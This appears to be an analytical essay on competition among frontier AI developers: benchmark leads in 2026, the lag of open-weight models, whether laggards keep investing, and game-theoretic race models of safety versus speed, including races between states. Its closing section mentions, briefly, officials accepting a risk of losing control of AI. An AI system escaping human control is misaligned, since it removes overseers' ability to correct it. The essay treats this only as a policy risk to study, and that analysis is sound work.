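The lead changed hands again in the fall. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch later put Astra at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and that it set a record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Hong (2026) names these two as the top models on the index in *How good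 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

From December 2024 to April 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was worth roughly four months of progress. OpenAI erased that lead in days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it must have started developing the model well before Fable 5.2 came out, so it didn't catch up by working harder in response. The dates on which public models take the lead are therefore weak evidence of how developers react to falling behind.

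Other tests rank the same models differently. In September, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Astra five points below Fable 5.1. Epoch later estimated a 99 percent chance that Astra was the more capable of the two, but that figure reflects uncertainty within Epoch's method, not the choice of tests. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering.

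A developer can thus trail overall and still have the best product for some customers. This should weaken the discouragement effect, because revenue doesn't depend on a single ranking.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best-measured followers are the developers of open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each model's score and counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached it:

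| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026. Its lag had grown from 64 days at release to 93 days by then, only because 29 days had passed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day and drops when its next model comes out, so a single figure depends heavily on the date.

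The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ability.

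Whichever figure is right, the followers are still competing, and leading models fall quickly in the rankings. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, that model ranked second of 151 when OpenAI released it in December 2025 and 44th of 242 within a year.

### Have trailing developers given up?

Few developers publish what they spend on building models, but Epoch estimates the computing power used to train some of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek went from about 5 points behind the leader with the May 2025 version of its R1 model to nearly 12 points behind with V4 Pro in April 2026. As it fell further behind, it used more computing power for final training runs, with V4 Pro taking about 2.4 times as much as the R1 version. The estimates don't cover experiments or salaries.

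Meta recovered from a larger deficit. Its Llama 4 Maverick was about ten points behind the leader in April 2025, and its Muse Spark was about three points behind a year later. Meta also changed its strategy as it caught up. It had let anyone download Llama 4 but offered Muse Spark only as a service.

The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less encouraging for laggards. Its Grok 4 was close to the top in July 2025, but Grok 4.3 was nine points behind in April 2026. Epoch's estimates suggest xAI used seven to eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI fell behind despite a very large effort.

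Some laggards instead compete by releasing their models' weights or cutting prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points at 60 percent of the price, and noted that a major American lab had just returned to open weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December 2026, when it was about six months behind. A developer that can't charge much for a second-best model gives up little by releasing it. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor, although lower costs could also explain the cut.

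A few AI developers have stopped competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI, an American start-up that had been building its own large models. Comparisons of current models leave out such companies, so they make trailing developers look less likely to give up than they are.

Low spending also doesn't prove that a follower is discouraged, because it may be trying hard but need much less compute to catch up than the leader needed to get there. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 about eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of the estimated training compute.

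### Why rising spending can't settle the question

Spending on AI has risen almost everywhere, but this is consistent with the prediction that followers try less hard, because the expected prize has risen too. Suppose two equal rivals compete in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100 and spend 25 each. A year later the prize is worth 250, and one side has an advantage that gives it odds of 3 to 1. Each now spends about 47. Their total spending has risen from 50 to 94, but it is a quarter less than the 125 they would have spent in an even contest.

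Comparing the two sides' budgets doesn't solve this, because in the example the leader and the laggard spend the same amount, just as two evenly matched rivals would. Their spending would differ only if the leader also had more to gain, as in a best-of-three series, or if one side had trouble raising money.

The history of the whole industry is just as hard to interpret. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. GPT-4 led for most of 2023, and the lead has changed often since then. The faster growth in 2023 had two more likely causes than GPT-4's long lead. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had just shown how large the market might be, and a small industry can grow faster than a large one.

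High spending also fits the prediction that effort peaks just before a lead becomes permanent. A developer that expects AI to speed up AI development may be spending heavily because it sees a last chance to get ahead. But Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power that run for several years, whereas a company that expected the race to end next year would want that power now. The contracts suggest that Anthropic expects to keep competing, though they are weak evidence because a winner would need the same capacity to serve its customers.

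A better test would find a surprise release that widened the gap for one developer but not for a similar one, then compare how both changed their plans for hiring and computing power over the next year. If leads discourage followers, the developer that fell further behind should cut its plans relative to the other. No such study exists yet, and the fall of 2026 is too recent for one.

So far, the evidence best fits a contest with temporary leads and repeated prizes. Followers have kept investing, one recovered from a ten-point deficit, and Anthropic overtook GPT-4 despite GPT-4's lead of nearly a year. But this doesn't rule out a decisive prize later.

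### Race models in which the gap matters

Most formal models of AI races are about caution more than spending. In the original model, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

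Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can win by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to that level without tempting its rival:

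leader's safety level = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.4 ahead can choose 0.8. The danger is greatest in a near-tie, and a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. Suppose two teams care only about winning (e = 1), and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 1/2. If both know both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3. In this model, a public index that measured leads accurately would raise the average risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) on how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects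 investment in safety.

The original model has two important limits. Capabilities are fixed, so teams can't respond to a lead by spending more. And only the winner can cause a disaster, so it doesn't matter how careless a losing team is.

#### When anyone's research can cause a disaster

In newer models, every developer's research adds to a common risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might go faster than is best for everyone. It may be impatient, it may ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, and it may fear that a rival will take the prize. A secure lead could remove the fear of a rival, but even a developer with no rivals would have the other two reasons to hurry.

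The same paper describes two related models. In one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more developers shifts resources from caution to speed. Total spending doesn't change, so developers' caution can't be judged from budgets alone. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time. They can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

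Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold each other to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and start to produce profits and risk, only when the firm deploys them, so a firm that keeps its side of an agreement can't tell in time whether its rival has done the same.

#### When progress builds on progress

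*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress as driven by research capacity. Capability speeds up a developer's own research, so a lead can help it pull further ahead. But knowledge also spreads, which lets the follower close a fixed fraction of the gap each month. The paper assumes that the follower keeps going even after the leader reaches its goal, so a lead doesn't end the risk from the follower.

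The follower also learns about safety at half the leader's full speed. Suppose both start from zero, and the leader reaches a given level of capability after 12 months with 12 units of safety knowledge. A follower that reaches that level three months after the leader has only 7.5 units. To have 12, it would have to arrive 12 months after the leader. Under this assumption, a close follower is more dangerous than a distant one because it reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge.

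The paper presents the difference in safety learning as an assumption of its scenario, not a finding about real developers. A follower could just as well learn from safety research that the leader publishes, and one version of the model includes such spillovers.

### Does a lead make developers more careful?

The argument for secure leaders is that a lead gives them time to slow down for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range. When capabilities are about to exceed it, the developer has to stop or slow down, and a leader can do so without losing first place for about as long as its rivals need to catch up.

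By that measure, leads have been short. Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5.2 by about a week before OpenAI's next model would have been ahead on Epoch's index. It had about three months against the best open-weight model. Both figures use public releases, but a developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, so its real lead could be longer or shorter.

OpenAI's lead with GPT-4, the longest on record, is consistent with the idea. OpenAI reported that it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it, and the release put the company ahead for almost a year. But nobody knows whether OpenAI would have hurried if a rival had been close.

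Even in close competition, a developer can be cautious about a particular system and still race. OpenAI put security restrictions on Astra only weeks before Astra and Fable 5.1 competed for first place. The restrictions hardly slowed OpenAI's research overall, though, because most of the computing power they freed went to other models.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that speed itself reduces safety. Researchers can use AI systems at one level of capability to study how to control the next, but faster progress gives them less time at each level. A leader that wins by racing therefore loses much of the time for safety research that its lead was supposed to provide.

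#### The desperate laggard

The opposing worry is that a developer far behind will cut corners because it can't win by working carefully, much as the follower in Liu's model gambles to get back into contention. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a reckless laggard does no harm because the leader still finishes first. The worry therefore applies only if the laggard might win by luck or could cause a disaster without winning.

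In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain these choices.

Participants who fell behind took more risks, and differences between participants probably don't explain this either. The unsafe option is faster, so people who prefer safety should fall behind more often, which would make laggards look more careful. The experiment is good evidence that falling behind can push a person toward risk, but it used an idealized game. A company also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers who might leave after an accident.

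Researchers can't yet use data from actual developers to choose between the two views. A test would need comparable records of each developer's precautions, such as how many weeks it spent on safety testing before a release, and of how far ahead or behind it was at the time. Both a near-tie and a large deficit could reduce care, so the test would also have to allow for caution that rises and falls as a developer's position improves, not just caution that rises steadily.

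### When the rivals are states

Repeated prizes explain the behavior of companies better than that of governments, because the two compete for different prizes. A company that falls behind can sell a second-best model, change its strategy or merge with a rival. A government that expects AI to decide military power has none of these options and may see falling behind as permanent.

The gap between countries also differs from the gap between companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yet in Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading American model, and three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. So far, the large American advantage in computing power has produced a fairly small lead among publicly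 released models.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. The country with better technology is more likely to win, but uncertainty gives the other a chance. In the paper's main case, racing has an 85 percent chance of being safe. A calculation with similar assumptions shows how the technology gap and the prize interact. Suppose a country's rival has paused, and racing would raise a 50 percent chance of winning to 70 percent and multiply any other starting odds by the same factor. Racing also brings a 15 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing.

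| Chance of winning if both pause | Loser gets nothing: pause / race | Loser gets half the prize: pause / race |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| 10 percent | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.51 |

If the loser gets nothing, a clear leader prefers to pause, but a country that is tied or behind prefers to race, so both worries about safety hold at once. If the loser still gets half the prize, every country in the table prefers to pause. The size of the winner's advantage matters more here than the size of the lead.

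Officials may overestimate that advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. These arguments concern what governments might do, and no government has yet openly faced such a choice. But they imply that a credible promise to share the benefits with the country that comes second would make a race safer without changing who leads.
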